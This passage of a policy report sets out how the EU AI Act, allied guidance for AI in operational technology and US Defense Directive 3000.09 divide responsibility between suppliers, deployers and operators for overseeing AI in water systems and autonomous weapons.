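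Suppliers can also try to use contracts to control how their products are used later. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures against the company and has moved to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A customer that insists on deciding every use takes on more of the responsibility for those uses, but the supplier remains responsible for defects it could have fixed.

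### What European law asks of suppliers and employers

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties for oversight on companies, not on individual operators. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret or override outputs, and stop the system safely.

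Under Article 26, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. In the chlorine case, the company would have to answer for the lack of training under Article 26, and the supplier might have to answer for the missing on-screen warning under Article 14.

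Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in water supply. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, which guides interpretation, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One example it gives is a system for monitoring water pressure.

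Software that shuts off the supply when it detects contamination should therefore count, but software that only schedules pumps for cheap electricity probably should not. The chlorine model is harder to classify because its failure endangers people, which fits the definition, but the company could argue that dosing is part of running the plant and not a separate protection. A company in doubt would be wise to meet the oversight duties, since a careful operator would want to do most of what they require.

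The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems, including those in water supply, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU product-safety laws, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until these dates, operators may be supervising systems that do not have to meet Article 14.

### Guidance for critical infrastructure

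Cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. The guidance is voluntary and applies to critical infrastructure in general, including water.

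The agencies' four principles are that owners and operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safety measures. In practice, this includes asking suppliers how their products use AI, keeping people involved in important decisions, and making sure equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails. The agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need in an outage, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

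This guidance is most useful to the water company before it buys the model. If the company asks the supplier how the software behaves when an analyser fails, it might learn about the fault before 6,000 households are affected. The guidance creates no new penalties, but after an accident an investigator could reasonably ask why a company had ignored it.

### Directive 3000.09

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, spreads responsibility from senior officials down to operators. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may operate, and then let it select targets within those limits.

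If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have had suitable training. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

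Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before use. A substantial change to the algorithm, targets or operating environment requires a new review. Investigators can therefore question people other than the operator.

Some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and their targets are objects such as missiles. Militaries automate these defences so that they can react quickly, but that speed leaves the operator little time to correct a mistake. The two fatal Patriot accidents in 2003 make it hard to argue that supervision alone is enough to keep such systems safe. Good testing and training are therefore more important for weapons that skip the review.

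| Condition for blaming an operator | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Directive 3000.09, 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understandable system, trained overseers | Clear status display, certified training |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
| Authority | Deployer must give it | "Appropriate" judgement by commanders and operators |
| Working control | Override and safe stop | Procedures for switching functions off |
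| Freedom from penalty | Not stated | Not stated |

Both sets of rules are strongest on knowledge and controls, which designers and trainers can supply. An organisation could comply with much of either set and still give operators too many decisions, or punish them for stopping the system.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for repeating the 2012 version's phrase about human judgement without clarifying it. A flexible standard can cover very different weapons, from a missile to a swarm of drones. But after an accident, a commander who approved a target area the day before and an operator who watched the attack could both claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement, and the phrase would not help investigators decide between them.

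The Pentagon may also have replaced the 2023 requirements, so anyone applying them should check for a newer version. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

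Outsiders have trouble judging how well the existing rules work. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a partial view of a related policy. That policy, a 2021 Pentagon memo, sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project.

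KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the ten projects reviewed had taken at least first steps to follow the responsible AI tenets. Four respondents said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The department has more than 300 projects, so these ten are too few to represent it, and some were at an early stage. The office responsible for teaching staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, so an operator who receives one of these systems may have few people to ask about when to override it.
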